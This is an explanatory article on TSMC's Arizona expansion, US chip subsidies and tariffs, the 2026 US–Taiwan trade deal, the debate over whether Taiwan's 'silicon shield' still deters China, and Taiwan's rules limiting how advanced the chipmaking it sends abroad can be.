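# Taiwan's response to CHIPS for America and the debate over its "silicon shield"

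## TSMC, the CHIPS Act and the factories in Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest maker of chips designed by other firms. It is based in Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people that China claims as its own territory and has vowed to take by force if necessary. Since 2020 the United States has pressed the company, and for a time paid it, to build factories in Arizona. By July 2026 TSMC's planned investment there had reached US$265 billion.

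That expansion troubles many Taiwanese because of the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips deters China from attacking Taiwan or would bring other countries to its defence. The idea applies both to China, which also buys these chips, and to the United States, which would have to decide whether to fight for them.

### What TSMC makes, and for whom

TSMC began in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government, the Dutch electronics company Philips and a few wealthy Taiwanese families. Its founder, Morris Chang, set it up to make chips only for other companies, which was unusual at the time. Because TSMC sold no chips of its own, customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor. Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm now design their chips and have TSMC manufacture them. TSMC holds about 70 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking.

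Taiwan's government put up nearly half of TSMC's starting capital. Today it owns about 6.4 percent through the National Development Fund, which makes it the largest single shareholder, though foreign investors own most of the company. That stake is too small to let the government dictate where TSMC builds. It has more influence through its legal power to approve or refuse large investments abroad.

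A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs usually 300 millimetres across. Over months, machines deposit, pattern and etch layers of material until each wafer carries many copies of the same chip. Some copies fail, and the proportion that work is called the yield. A new fab with poor yields can lose money on every wafer, even if its equipment is modern.

Engineers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and label it 3nm, 2nm and so on, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. The labels once tracked a physical dimension of the transistor but are now closer to model names, and no working part of a 2nm chip measures two nanometres. A new node allows more transistors in the same area, or the same computation with less electricity. The leading edge is the newest node in volume production.

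Advanced packaging follows fabrication and joins several chips, such as a processor and its memory, into one high-performance unit. For AI, this matters nearly as much as the process node, because an AI processor handles data so fast that it would sit idle unless its memory were very close. A country with leading-edge fabs but no advanced packaging would have to ship its wafers abroad to turn them into AI chips.

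TSMC does both jobs, and Nvidia's AI processors depend on it for both. Only Samsung and Intel come near it in manufacturing processors at the newest nodes. TSMC's lead is partly due to the industry and workforce around it. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) points to a supply of skilled workers and more than 300 Taiwanese firms that together cover chip design, the masks used to print circuits, fabrication, packaging and testing. A rival can buy the same machines more easily than it can build a similar network of firms.

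Fabs in Taiwan make about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips (processors), the kind AI requires, according to the same Stimson analysis, published in May 2026. The figure counts chips by where they are made, regardless of who designed them, and excludes memory chips, where South Korean firms lead. Stimson gives no source for it, and figures close to 90 percent have circulated since about 2021, so it is better read as a rough estimate than as a new measurement. Broader definitions of "advanced" produce lower shares. For example, Taiwan News reported in March 2025 that the research firm TrendForce put Taiwan's share at 71 percent.

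### The Arizona commitments

TSMC has raised its Arizona plan four times. The July 2026 announcement by NIST, the standards institute inside the US Commerce Department, covers the last three totals in the table, starting with an original commitment of US$65 billion and followed by two additions of US$100 billion each.

| Date | Running total | What TSMC added | US policy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
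| May 2020 | US$12 billion | First fab | Pressure from the first Trump administration; no subsidy law yet |
| December 2022 | About US$40 billion | Second fab | CHIPS and Science Act, signed four months earlier |
| April 2024 | More than US$65 billion | Third fab | CHIPS award of up to US$6.6 billion in grants, final in November 2024 |
| March 2025 | US$165 billion | Three fabs, two packaging plants, a research centre | Tariff threats from the second Trump administration |
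| July 2026 | US$265 billion | Four fabs, more advanced packaging | Trade and investment deal of January 2026 |

These figures are plans rather than spending to date. Stimson counted one of the six fabs then planned as operating in May 2026, reportedly with high yields. Asked at an earnings conference whether TSMC would spend the newly announced US$100 billion over three years or five, its chairman, C.C. Wei, declined to give a firm timetable and said the pace would depend on the market and on customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). At the same conference, TSMC said it expects to spend US$60–64 billion in 2026 on all its plants worldwide, so the Arizona total equals more than four years of the whole company's investment at the current rate.

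The last column of the table shows what Washington was doing when TSMC acted, but the timing doesn't prove that Washington was the cause. The Commerce Department presents the July 2026 investment as a result of the January deal. Wei thanked the administration for its support but attributed the investment to "strong multi-year demand" from American customers. TSMC's accounts make that explanation credible. *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion* (Chan, 2026) reported a quarterly profit of about US$22 billion, up 77 percent in a year. Chip industry sources cited by Taiwan News in 2025 attributed the expansion mainly to fear, among customers and in Washington, that Chinese aggression could cut off supply. The article also mentions shortages of electricity, water and land in Taiwan. TSMC would probably have built some of these fabs abroad under any US president, but it seems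 unlikely that the sums would have grown so fast without pressure from Washington.

### From grants to tariffs

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 responded to a long decline in American chipmaking. The United States fabricated 37 percent of the world's wafers in 1990 and less than 10 percent by 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. Building and running a fab costs more in America than in Taiwan, and the Biden administration chose to cover part of the difference. The act provided US$39 billion for manufacturing incentives, mainly grants, and a separate tax credit worth 25 percent of qualifying investment.

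TSMC's award was up to US$6.6 billion in grants and up to US$5 billion in loans, which the Commerce Department would release as the company met construction and production milestones. The grants equalled about a tenth of the US$65 billion TSMC had by then promised to invest. The tax credit drew less attention but was potentially worth more than the grants. It covered a quarter of qualifying investment, so it would exceed US$8 billion even if only half of the US$65 billion qualified.

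President Trump replaced the offer of new grants with a threat of tariffs, which companies could avoid by building in America. In a speech to Congress in March 2025, a day after TSMC's first US$100 billion increase, he called the CHIPS Act a horrible thing and said that TSMC was getting no money for the new plants and had come to avoid tariffs. That account leaves out the tax credit, which Congress kept. In July 2025 Trump signed a law raising it to 35 percent. New grants stopped, but a large subsidy grew alongside the tariff threat, so the change in policy was less clear-cut than supporters of either administration tend to suggest.

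The legal basis for a tariff on chips is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president tax imports on national security grounds. Trump used it on 14 January 2026, the day before the deal with Taiwan, to put a 25 percent duty on what his proclamation called "a very narrow category of semiconductors" (quoted by the law firm Thompson Hine). Stan (2026) explained in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the duty applies only to logic chips within set bands of performance and memory bandwidth, which covers AI processors but not those in laptops. It also exempts seven uses, including research, consumer electronics and, most importantly, American data centres.

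The tariff has so far taxed very little because most AI processors go to data centres, which it exempts. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, counted US$143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States largely free of the tariff in the first half of 2026. The measure's force comes from the prospect of a wider tariff. A Commerce Department report that will bear on the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July and had not appeared by late August. In early September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Washington had not issued the broad tariff by 26 November.

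### The deal of January 2026

Taiwan negotiated under that threat and a general US tariff of 20 percent on its goods. On 15 January 2026, the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart in the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on investment. These offices serve in place of embassies because Washington and Taipei have no formal diplomatic relations.

Under the main terms in the Commerce Department's fact sheet, Taiwanese semiconductor and technology companies will invest at least US$250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI. Taiwan will also provide at least US$250 billion in credit guarantees to help Taiwanese suppliers follow the large firms to the United States. In return, the United States would hold its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent.

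The second of the two large sums consists of credit guarantees, under which the government repays lenders only if borrowers default. The guarantees may lead to a great deal of private investment or very little, but people often add the two sums together and speak of US$500 billion. NIST's July release encourages this by calling the second sum "additional Taiwan investment". The first sum also overlaps with the plans described above because, as Chan notes, it includes spending by TSMC.

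The 15 percent rate is not added to the ordinary duty that the United States charges most trading partners, known as the most-favoured-nation rate. Taiwanese officials prize this technical concession. The total duty on a product with an ordinary rate of 4 percent is 15 percent rather than 19. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Japan, South Korea and the European Union had secured the same rate. Taiwanese manufacturers compete with companies from all three.

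The important clause for the chip industry applies only if the United States widens its Section 232 duties on semiconductors. A Taiwanese company building new capacity in America could then import up to 2.5 times that planned capacity free of those duties during construction, and would pay a reduced rate on anything above the quota. Once the plant is complete, the duty-free allowance would fall to 1.5 times the new capacity.

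A firm building a fab with a capacity of 10,000 wafers a month could import chips equivalent to 25,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction. When the fab opened, the allowance would fall to 15,000, but the fab's own output of 10,000 would keep the firm's untaxed supply to American customers at 25,000, with more of it made in the United States. To supply more duty-free, the firm would have to build again. The scheme therefore rewards continuous construction, and TSMC, which has the largest building programme, stands to gain the largest allowance.

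Much remains unsettled, including which products count towards a quota. According to Focus Taiwan, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who leads Taiwan's negotiating team, has said the government will help companies negotiate their quotas individually and has asked Washington to confirm the preferential terms before any chip tariff begins.

### Changed in part, and not yet ratified

A second text, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, followed in February 2026. It put the 15 percent rate in writing and added Taiwan's side of the deal. Taiwan would remove or reduce 99 percent of its tariff barriers and planned to buy about US$85 billion worth of American energy, aircraft and power equipment from 2025 through 2029, according to the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Taiwan's legislature must review the agreement before it can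 enter into force.

Taiwan's cabinet meant to send both texts to the legislature together. Then, also in February, the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump had exceeded presidential authority in imposing the "reciprocal" tariffs, which the deal had reduced. The administration replaced them with a temporary worldwide tariff of 10 percent, which ran until July. It also began two investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a law against unfair foreign trade practices, to reimpose the tariffs on a firmer legal basis.

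The first investigation concerned goods made with forced labour. It led to a 10 percent tariff on some Taiwanese products from 24 July, again without stacking, though Cheng said at the time that the tariff was not final (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final*, 2026). The second concerned excess manufacturing capacity. On 25 November USTR proposed a tariff of up to 15 percent on Taiwanese goods and suggested exempting semiconductors, among other products (張, *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*, Newtalk, 2026).

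The new rate would replace the current 10 percent, so Taiwan's negotiators are working to confirm a higher tariff than their exporters pay today. They are doing so because the alternative could be higher still. If USTR finds Taiwan's commitments unsatisfactory, it may consider 25 percent on all products, less any existing Section 301 duties, according to a cabinet statement in 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026). The cabinet said it was confident that both sides would keep to 15 percent.

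According to the same statement, the general 15 percent rate would cover traditional industrial and farm goods, which make up a little over a fifth of Taiwan's exports to the United States. Semiconductors, computers and communications equipment make up more than 70 percent. Their tariff treatment depends on Section 232 and the January memorandum, which the court's ruling did not affect. Parts of the memorandum are already in effect. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in May that Washington would apply its concessions on Section 232 goods other than semiconductors retroactively from 1 May.

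Cheng said on 26 November that the cabinet would send the trade agreement and the memorandum to the legislature for ratification only after the US excess-capacity case had closed and the 15 percent rate was secure (謝, 2026, *美車何時進口零關稅*). USTR's public hearings in that case begin on 25 January 2027.

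## How chips are supposed to protect Taiwan, and whether Arizona weakens that

The term "silicon shield" comes from the journalist Craig Addison, a former editor of *Electronic Business Asia*. Addison (2000), in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, wrote that Taiwan could take comfort from this shield whether or not Washington built a missile shield in East Asia. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. Addison meant computers and networking equipment as much as chips, and he mentioned TSMC alongside the computer makers Acer and Quanta.

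He argued that an attack would cut off much of the world's supply and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. China would therefore "have to think long and hard", and American intervention was "highly probable". He cited the 1991 Gulf War as a precedent because he thought the US-led coalition had fought more for Kuwait's oil than for Kuwait itself.

Addison was surer by May 2001, when he previewed his book *Silicon Shield* in the Taipei Times and called American intervention "certain". President George W. Bush had said the month before that the US military would protect Taiwan, and Addison suggested that high-tech trade might be part of the reason. He later made a documentary, and a review in the Taipei Times (2009) described its thesis as being that the chip had "guaranteed Taiwan's survival".

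President Tsai Ing-wen brought the idea of a "silicon shield" to a wider audience with a 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs*, according to a 2024 article in the magazine *Domino Theory*. By then the term referred to leading-edge chips, which are much harder to replace than notebook computers.

The two halves of Addison's argument, Chinese restraint and American intervention, need separate tests, because either could be true without the other.

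### Why China might hold back

Chinese factories use chips from Taiwan. A war would stop the supply by damaging the fabs or closing the ports. The shortage would hurt China's economy, so leaders who care about growth would put off an attack.

Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, told Domino Theory that this made more sense in 2000. China then needed Taiwanese help to build up its technology sector, and TSMC was eager to expand there. Much of that dependence remains. China bought more than US$100 billion worth of Taiwanese chips in 2021, and Domino Theory put Taiwan's share of Chinese chip imports at about 36 percent.

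US export controls have weakened the silicon shield argument for the most advanced chips, where Taiwan is strongest. They restrict Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips TSMC makes, so China has less to lose if the newest fabs stop. Losing the supply of AI processors in a war would now probably hurt American companies more than Chinese ones.

China is also trying to make its own chips. In 2024 it was far from its target of 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2025, but Kuanchu Chou, a researcher at National Chengchi University in Taipei, told Domino Theory that Beijing wants self-sufficiency more than it wants the best technology. If so, Beijing can reduce this deterrent whatever Taiwan does.

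Even heavy dependence on Taiwan's chips deters only leaders who would put the economy first. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, argued in 2022 that China does not behave in ways that seem rational to people in democracies. Chien-Huei Wu of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, told Domino Theory that China would invade out of nationalism, whatever happened to TSMC. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2023 that semiconductors would neither cause China to invade Taiwan nor stop it from doing so.

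There is very little evidence of what Beijing's leaders think about this. A reviewer of Addison's later film complained in the Taipei Times (2022) that it offered no insight from the Chinese side. The long peace does not show that chips deter China, since China also did not invade in the decades before Taiwan had a chip industry.

Some people fear that the fabs could instead invite an attack, because China might want to seize them. It would probably gain little by doing so. John Cheng, a retired businessman, pointed out in the Taipei Times in October 2025 that TSMC relies on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and American designs. He argued that Western governments would cut these off and a captured TSMC would "freeze in place". But that would not stop a government that wanted the island for other reasons and was prepared to lose the fabs.

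The Taiwanese experts Domino Theory interviewed generally agreed that this half of the silicon shield is out of date, but they disagreed much more about the American half.

### Why the United States might fight

American companies and armed forces rely on Taiwanese fabs, and an attack or blockade would cut them off. For this to deter China, the damage would have to be bad enough that an American president would rather fight than accept it, and Chinese leaders would have to expect that choice.

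Roger Liu, in *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026), cites US agencies' estimate that Taiwan supplies over 90 percent of the advanced logic chips the United States imports. He also cites research that found TSMC's chips in F-35 fighters and secure communications networks, and estimates that a major disruption could raise US logic chip prices by more than 50 percent.

A US government analysis, public by early 2023, estimated that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cost the world economy up to US$2.5 trillion. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the cost at about US$5 trillion for a blockade and US$10 trillion, roughly a tenth of world output, for a war. The Bloomberg totals include lost trade and financial shocks as well as missing chips, so they show why governments want to prevent a war but not how much of that motive comes from semiconductors.

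The argument is weakest where it moves from a strong American interest to military action, as Addison's comparison with Kuwait helps to show. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, but crews put the fires out within a year and most of the oil was still underground. A wrecked fab would take years to replace and would also need its engineers and suppliers back. Chips therefore give Washington a strong reason to prevent a war, but a weaker one to join it after the fabs have stopped. If a blockade left the fabs intact, American chip buyers might even press for a quick deal with Beijing.

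Washington also has reasons to defend Taiwan that have nothing to do with chips. Wu mentioned American leadership in the region, credibility as a supporter of democracies, and the security of Japan, a treaty ally. Cheng thinks the United States would fight to prevent the collapse of the regional order, and that its intervention would "not be for TSMC". If they are right, chips are a secondary reason for Washington to defend Taiwan.

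Past American behaviour does little to distinguish these motives. When China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait in 1996, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison read this partly as a warning not to disrupt Taiwan's exports, but he offered no evidence that exports influenced Clinton. Domino Theory counted at least 41 notifications to Congress of arms sales to Taiwan since talks on the Arizona fab began in 2017, compared with 27 in the previous decade. But relations between Washington and Beijing worsened over the same years, which could explain the increase equally well.

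Joe Biden said that American forces would defend Taiwan, while Trump has returned to the older policy of not saying whether they would.

### What Arizona changes

Moving American chip orders to Arizona barely reduces China's dependence on Taiwan. The argument over TSMC's expansion is about whether the United States would still have enough at stake to fight for Taiwan.

Some worry that Arizona weakens Taiwan's protection because the more chips it can supply, the fewer Washington would lose in a war over Taiwan. A president would then have less reason to risk American lives, and Beijing can see that too. Simon Tang made this case in the Taipei Times in October 2025, warning that American demands threatened the silicon shield. According to Roger Liu, Taiwanese critics worry especially about moving advanced research and leading-edge production abroad.

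Tai Chih-yen, of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, is concerned instead about control of TSMC. In an interview reported by Chen, Lien and colleagues in *Trump Predicts US Will Return to Dominate Global Chip Production*, he noted that Washington has often required foreign-owned firms in key industries to operate independently of their parent companies. It could one day ask the same of TSMC's American business. Tai sees no clear mechanism to keep TSMC's interests aligned with Taiwan's.

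One reply is that know-how matters more than where factories are. Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos, a lawyer living in Taiwan, argued in Ketagalan Media in February 2026 that companies can add capacity anywhere with enough money and time, but that the newest processes depend on engineers and suppliers who are hard to move. At the time, Arizona was making 4nm chips, while Taiwan had begun volume production at 2nm. Taiwan's government wants to keep such a gap through its N-2 rule for overseas fabs.

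Herrera Ramos accepts that Taiwan's leverage could weaken if Washington pushes until the technological gap closes. TSMC's plans have since moved in that direction. The July 2026 expansion is for fabs at 2nm and below, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reported that the company also expects to make A14, the generation after 2nm, in Phoenix. TSMC has not said when.

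Another reply is that the investment ties the two economies together. In May 2026 the Stimson Center argued that deeper cooperation on AI chips could strengthen the shield by giving Washington a greater interest in Taiwan's security, but said that American pressure had damaged Taiwanese trust. Herrera Ramos expects that, because of the Arizona fabs, a crisis in the Taiwan Strait would directly hurt American workers, investors and politicians.

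In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, the American China specialist Lyle Goldstein (2026) agrees that this could happen and thinks it dangerous. He welcomes the factories but fears that they could help draw the United States into a war with a nuclear-armed China. He writes that the investment may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. He argues that guarding TSMC's plants in Taiwan cannot justify military intervention.

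A fab in Phoenix gives Americans a reason to care about fabs in Taiwan, as Goldstein and the optimists both assume, but only while the Phoenix fab depends on Taiwan's research, engineers, suppliers or packaging plants. If the Arizona fabs could run without Taiwan, their owners and workers might profit from a war that shut down their main competitor. TSMC has described its aim in Arizona as an "independent leading edge semiconductor manufacturing cluster", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that integration will protect Taiwan indefinitely.

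Others deny that Taiwan has a reliable shield to lose. Cheng calls it a "comforting illusion" and sees TSMC's foreign investments as sound business. Roger Liu takes a middle position, treating the shield as a changing mix of leverage and vulnerability, because the concentration of chipmaking that makes other countries want to protect Taiwan also tempts them to coerce it or find other suppliers. His account fits the evidence best. Chips probably do make Washington more attentive to Taiwan, and TSMC's Arizona plants are one result of that attention.

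### Trump's forecasts and Taiwan's count of factories

How far Arizona could replace Taiwan depends on capacity. In June 2026, President Trump said that the United States would have nearly half of the chip market "very soon", according to The Standard's *US will have nearly 50 percent of chip market very soon*. He told CNBC that it would have "40 to 50 to 60%" of the chips by about the time he leaves office, in January 2029, and that TSMC and other chipmakers were "leaving Taiwan".

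Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economy minister, replied on 2 July that TSMC had announced 16 new fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, and that the United States would never build that many. Tseng, Lin and Chao (2026) report in *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* that he cited the same plans when asked whether the American expansion could weaken the silicon shield.

Two weeks later, on 16 July, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, gave a lower number when the company announced its latest US$100 billion for Arizona. He said TSMC was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan "over the next several years", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The numbers may differ because the two men counted different things.

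Taiwan's government used Wei's figure the same day to calm fears about the Arizona announcement. Cabinet spokesperson Michelle Lee said the 13 plants would help keep most of TSMC's capacity and its most advanced technology in Taiwan, and that the government was securing land, water and electricity for them. The Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA) added that TSMC already operates 19 advanced process and packaging facilities in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). NIST counts 12 planned facilities in the United States.

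If TSMC builds everything on both lists, it will have 32 advanced facilities in Taiwan and 12 in the United States (27 percent of the total). Today it has one working fab in Arizona, or 5 percent of the current total. These figures are only a rough guide, because a packaging plant counts the same as a huge wafer fab.

Trump's forecast fails on arithmetic if he means all chips. Roger Liu cites a 2023 estimate by the US International Trade Commission that Taiwan had about 21 percent of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity. Moving every fab in Taiwan to America would lift the American share from just under 10 percent to only about 30 percent. Asked about the forecast, a scholar named Cunningham told Focus Taiwan there was "not a chance" it would come true.

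Taiwan's share of advanced chips is far larger. The same commission put it at about 92 percent for logic chips below 10nm. In May 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association (an American trade group) and Boston Consulting Group put Taiwan's share of this capacity lower, at 69 percent in 2022, and forecast that it would fall to 47 percent in 2032 while America's rose from zero to 28 percent. They made that forecast before TSMC added US$200 billion to its Arizona plans.

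Estimates for TSMC alone vary widely. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* predicted that half of the company's leading-edge production would be in the United States by 2029. This prediction appears to be based on Arizona's share of TSMC's investment, which is a poor guide to output because American fabs cost more and those funded by money pledged now may not produce wafers for years.

Lien Hsien-ming, president of the Chung-Hua Institution, based his estimate on the construction schedule instead. He expected less than 15 percent of TSMC's advanced processes to be in the United States by the end of Trump's term, according to Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026). His method is better, although he made the estimate in January, before the latest expansion. The new plants are unlikely to change the estimate much, since few of them could be producing by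 early 2029.

Trump has also overstated TSMC's investment. At the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, he put the company's total at US$365 billion after Wei mentioned an additional US$100 billion. TSMC then said Wei had meant the sum announced in July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

### Could Arizona replace Taiwan in 2030?

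Only the first Arizona fab is producing chips now, at 4nm. TSMC plans to start volume production of 3nm chips at the second fab in the second half of 2027. It expects the third to make 2nm chips and a successor called A16 by the end of the decade. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment will start going into the third fab in September 2027, so production could begin somewhat earlier. TSMC has broken ground on the fourth and fifth fabs but gave no production date for the fifth.

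A statement by Wei allows a rough estimate. Before the July expansion, when TSMC planned six fabs in Arizona, he said the state would have around 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2nm and below "after completion", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. The first two fabs are for older nodes, so the other four would provide that 30 percent. If total capacity is 100 units and the four fabs are equal in size, each provides 7.5 units, and fabs outside Arizona, nearly all of them in Taiwan, provide 70.

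If all 70 of those units are running by 2030 and only the third Arizona fab is at full output, Arizona would have 7.5 units out of 77.5, or about 10 percent. With the fourth fab at full output too, it would have 15 out of 85, or about 18 percent. This range is consistent with Lien's estimate for 2029. Delays in Taiwan would raise Arizona's share, and delays in Arizona would lower it.

If only the newest process generation counts as leading edge, Arizona's share could be zero. TSMC plans to begin volume production of A14 in 2028 and of two improved versions in 2029. Unless TSMC brings A14 to Arizona unusually fast, its plants there will be at least one generation behind in 2030.

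If a war then stopped production in Taiwan, Arizona would have to grow to between six and ten times its size to restore TSMC's output at 2nm and below. It could not do that quickly. TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 and, even with normal help from Taiwan, will need about two more years to start volume production there. Samsung and Intel could take some orders, but Wei says customers need about five years to adopt a new manufacturer's technology. He has a commercial interest in saying so, though chip designers have to rework their products for each manufacturer's process.

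AI processors also need packaging, which would be another bottleneck. TSMC did not begin early construction of its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona until 2026, according to GeekRadar.

But Washington would not need to replace every chip Taiwan supplies. Apple expects to receive more than 100 million chips from the first Arizona fab in 2026. In an emergency, the government could redirect that capacity to weapons, communications and other essential uses, which need far fewer chips than smartphones and data centres. By 2030 Arizona could probably protect the American military from the worst of a shortage, but the technology industry would still suffer enormous losses.

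In 2030, the United States would therefore still have a strong economic reason to prevent a war over Taiwan. That reason could be considerably weaker by the late 2030s if TSMC completes all 12 American facilities and makes its newest chips there. But the Stimson Center thinks American chip production is unlikely to keep pace with growing demand, which would leave the country reliant on imports even as its output rises.

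## Taiwan's rules on sending advanced chip technology abroad

TSMC needs approval from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA) for large investments abroad, which gives the government a say in how far Arizona trails Taiwan. Officials say the government will keep the most advanced technology at home, and they often describe the policy as "N-1" or "N-2", where N is Taiwan's newest node. An overseas fab may use only technology at least one generation behind N under N-1, and at least two generations behind under N-2.

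Neither term appears in the law, which gives the ministry a general power to refuse. Officials have described the limit differently at different times.

### Article 22

Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Statute, as amended by the legislature in April 2025, requires a company to obtain approval before investing abroad if the investment goes to a listed country or region, involves a listed industry or technology, or reaches a set amount. The company can make any other foreign investment first and report it afterwards.

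The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025), the official English text, gives four grounds on which the ministry may refuse all or part of an application or attach conditions to it:

- The investment affects national security.
- It has a negative impact on Taiwan's economic development.
- It affects the government's compliance with international treaties or agreements.
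- The company has broken labour rules and caused a major dispute that remains unresolved.

The first two grounds are broad enough to cover almost any leading-edge fab. The ministry can also act after the money has left Taiwan. If one of the four grounds later applies to how the foreign business operates, the ministry can order changes and, in serious cases, withdrawal of the investment.

Under the new Article 67-3, a company that invests without approval faces a fine of NT$50,000 to NT$1 million (about US$1,500 to US$31,000), and the ministry can set a deadline for it to correct, stop or withdraw the investment. Each failure to comply after that can bring a fine of NT$500,000 to NT$10 million. Under the text promulgated on 7 May 2025, the higher range also applies to companies that ignore the conditions of an approval or an order to withdraw.

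The largest fine is about US$307,000. TSMC recently earned about US$22 billion in a quarter, or roughly the amount of the fine every two minutes. An order to stop would matter far more, at least before construction. Once a fab was running in Arizona, Taiwan would find it very hard to enforce a withdrawal that Washington opposed.

Before the amendment, companies needed prior approval only for investments over NT$1.5 billion (about US$46 million), the Taipei Times reported in April 2025. Su Chi-yen, a senior official in the MOEA's investment review department, said the revision would extend prior approval to investments in some designated regions and industries. A small company taking sensitive technology abroad could then need approval even for a small investment. The revision changes little for TSMC, which invests billions of dollars at a time in Arizona and already needed approval.

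It is unclear whether the amended article is in force. The legislature left the start date of Articles 22 and 67-3 to the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. The ministry's English text still gave no date in December 2025, and the Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li also says the date is to be determined. No cabinet order setting the date has been found, and no new regulation listing the countries, industries, technologies and amounts that trigger a review, though either may exist. Until the amendment takes effect, the ministry must apply the older version of Article 22.

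### The list of core technologies

Taiwan also has a list of "national core key technologies" under a separate law, the National Security Act. The legislature amended the act in 2022 to protect trade secrets in these technologies as a matter of national security. The Taipei prosecutor 楊石宇 (2024) describes the change as the top tier of a graded system for protecting trade secrets, meant to safeguard industrial competitiveness and national security.

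According to a post on SemiWiki, a chip industry discussion site, the list includes manufacturing processes at 14nm and below, heterogeneous integration (packaging that joins different kinds of chip), and the design of high-performance AI chips.

Every process that TSMC runs or plans in Arizona is well below 14nm, so prosecutors can use the list to pursue anyone who steals the details of one. But the list does not determine which processes TSMC may use in its own fabs abroad. It covers both 12nm and 2nm processes, whereas N-1 and N-2 depend on how far apart the nodes are. The cabinet could adopt the list for Article 22's technology test, but TSMC's fabs would still need approval because of their cost, and the ministry would still have to decide how old a process must be before it can go abroad.

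### What officials have said

In November 2024 J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, told legislators that TSMC could not yet make 2nm chips abroad because Taiwan had rules to protect its technology. Seven months earlier, TSMC had promised to make 2nm chips at its third Arizona fab. In January 2025 Kuo dropped the objection, saying that "times have changed" and that private companies should make such decisions themselves.

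That public position lasted about two months. When TSMC and President Trump announced the first extra US$100 billion for Arizona in March 2025, the Presidential Office cited the Industrial Innovation Statute and said the most advanced chipmaking technology would stay in Taiwan, the Taipei Times reported. The cabinet promised a thorough legal review. The Taipei Times also reported Premier Cho Jung-tai as saying that the government had been in close contact with TSMC but learned the deal was final only when it was officially announced. In April, as the legislature took up Article 22, Cho described the limit as N-1.

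Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology Council, gave the limit as N-2 in late 2025. This rule was formally stricter, but TSMC's production in Arizona already fitted it. When Fortune (2025) reported in March that the first Arizona fab was mass-producing 4nm chips, Taiwan's newest node in production was 3nm, so the gap was one generation. TSMC began volume production at 2nm in Taiwan in the fourth quarter, according to Focus Taiwan, which widened the gap to two generations.

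After TSMC's July 2026 announcement, the MOEA promised "three priorities" for Taiwan. The island would keep the largest manufacturing capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete industrial ecosystem, as CNA's *台積電擴大投資美國 經濟部：確保台灣3個優先* (2026) reported. Focus Taiwan's English account of the cabinet and ministry statements mentions neither N-2 nor Article 22.

Officials then gave assurances about TSMC's research and technology. In September, the science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, was asked about rumours that TSMC would build six more fabs in Texas. He said the decision was for the company's board, and added that TSMC's research and development would stay rooted in Taiwan and that this policy would never change, according to 三立新聞網's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區 吳誠文：根留台灣不會改變* (2026). By October, Kung Ming-hsin, the current economy minister, was being asked whether Americans would gain control of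 2nm and other advanced processes. He replied that TSMC's core technology would remain in its own hands and that the company could not possibly transfer it to outsiders, 三立新聞網 reported.

Those last two promises are much weaker than N-2, because TSMC could keep its main research in Taiwan, share nothing with outsiders and still run its newest node in Phoenix. The promise to keep the "most advanced technology" in Taiwan does limit what TSMC can make abroad, but it amounts to N-1 at most, and no official has specified a number of generations since July.

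### Counting the generations

The N-1 and N-2 rules are less precise than they look, because what they allow depends on how a generation is defined and when generations are counted, as TSMC's timetable shows.

| Process | Start of production in Taiwan | Start of production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 4nm | 2022 | Late 2024 |
| 3nm | December 2022 | Second half of 2027 (planned) |
| 2nm | Fourth quarter of 2025 | By the end of the decade (planned) |
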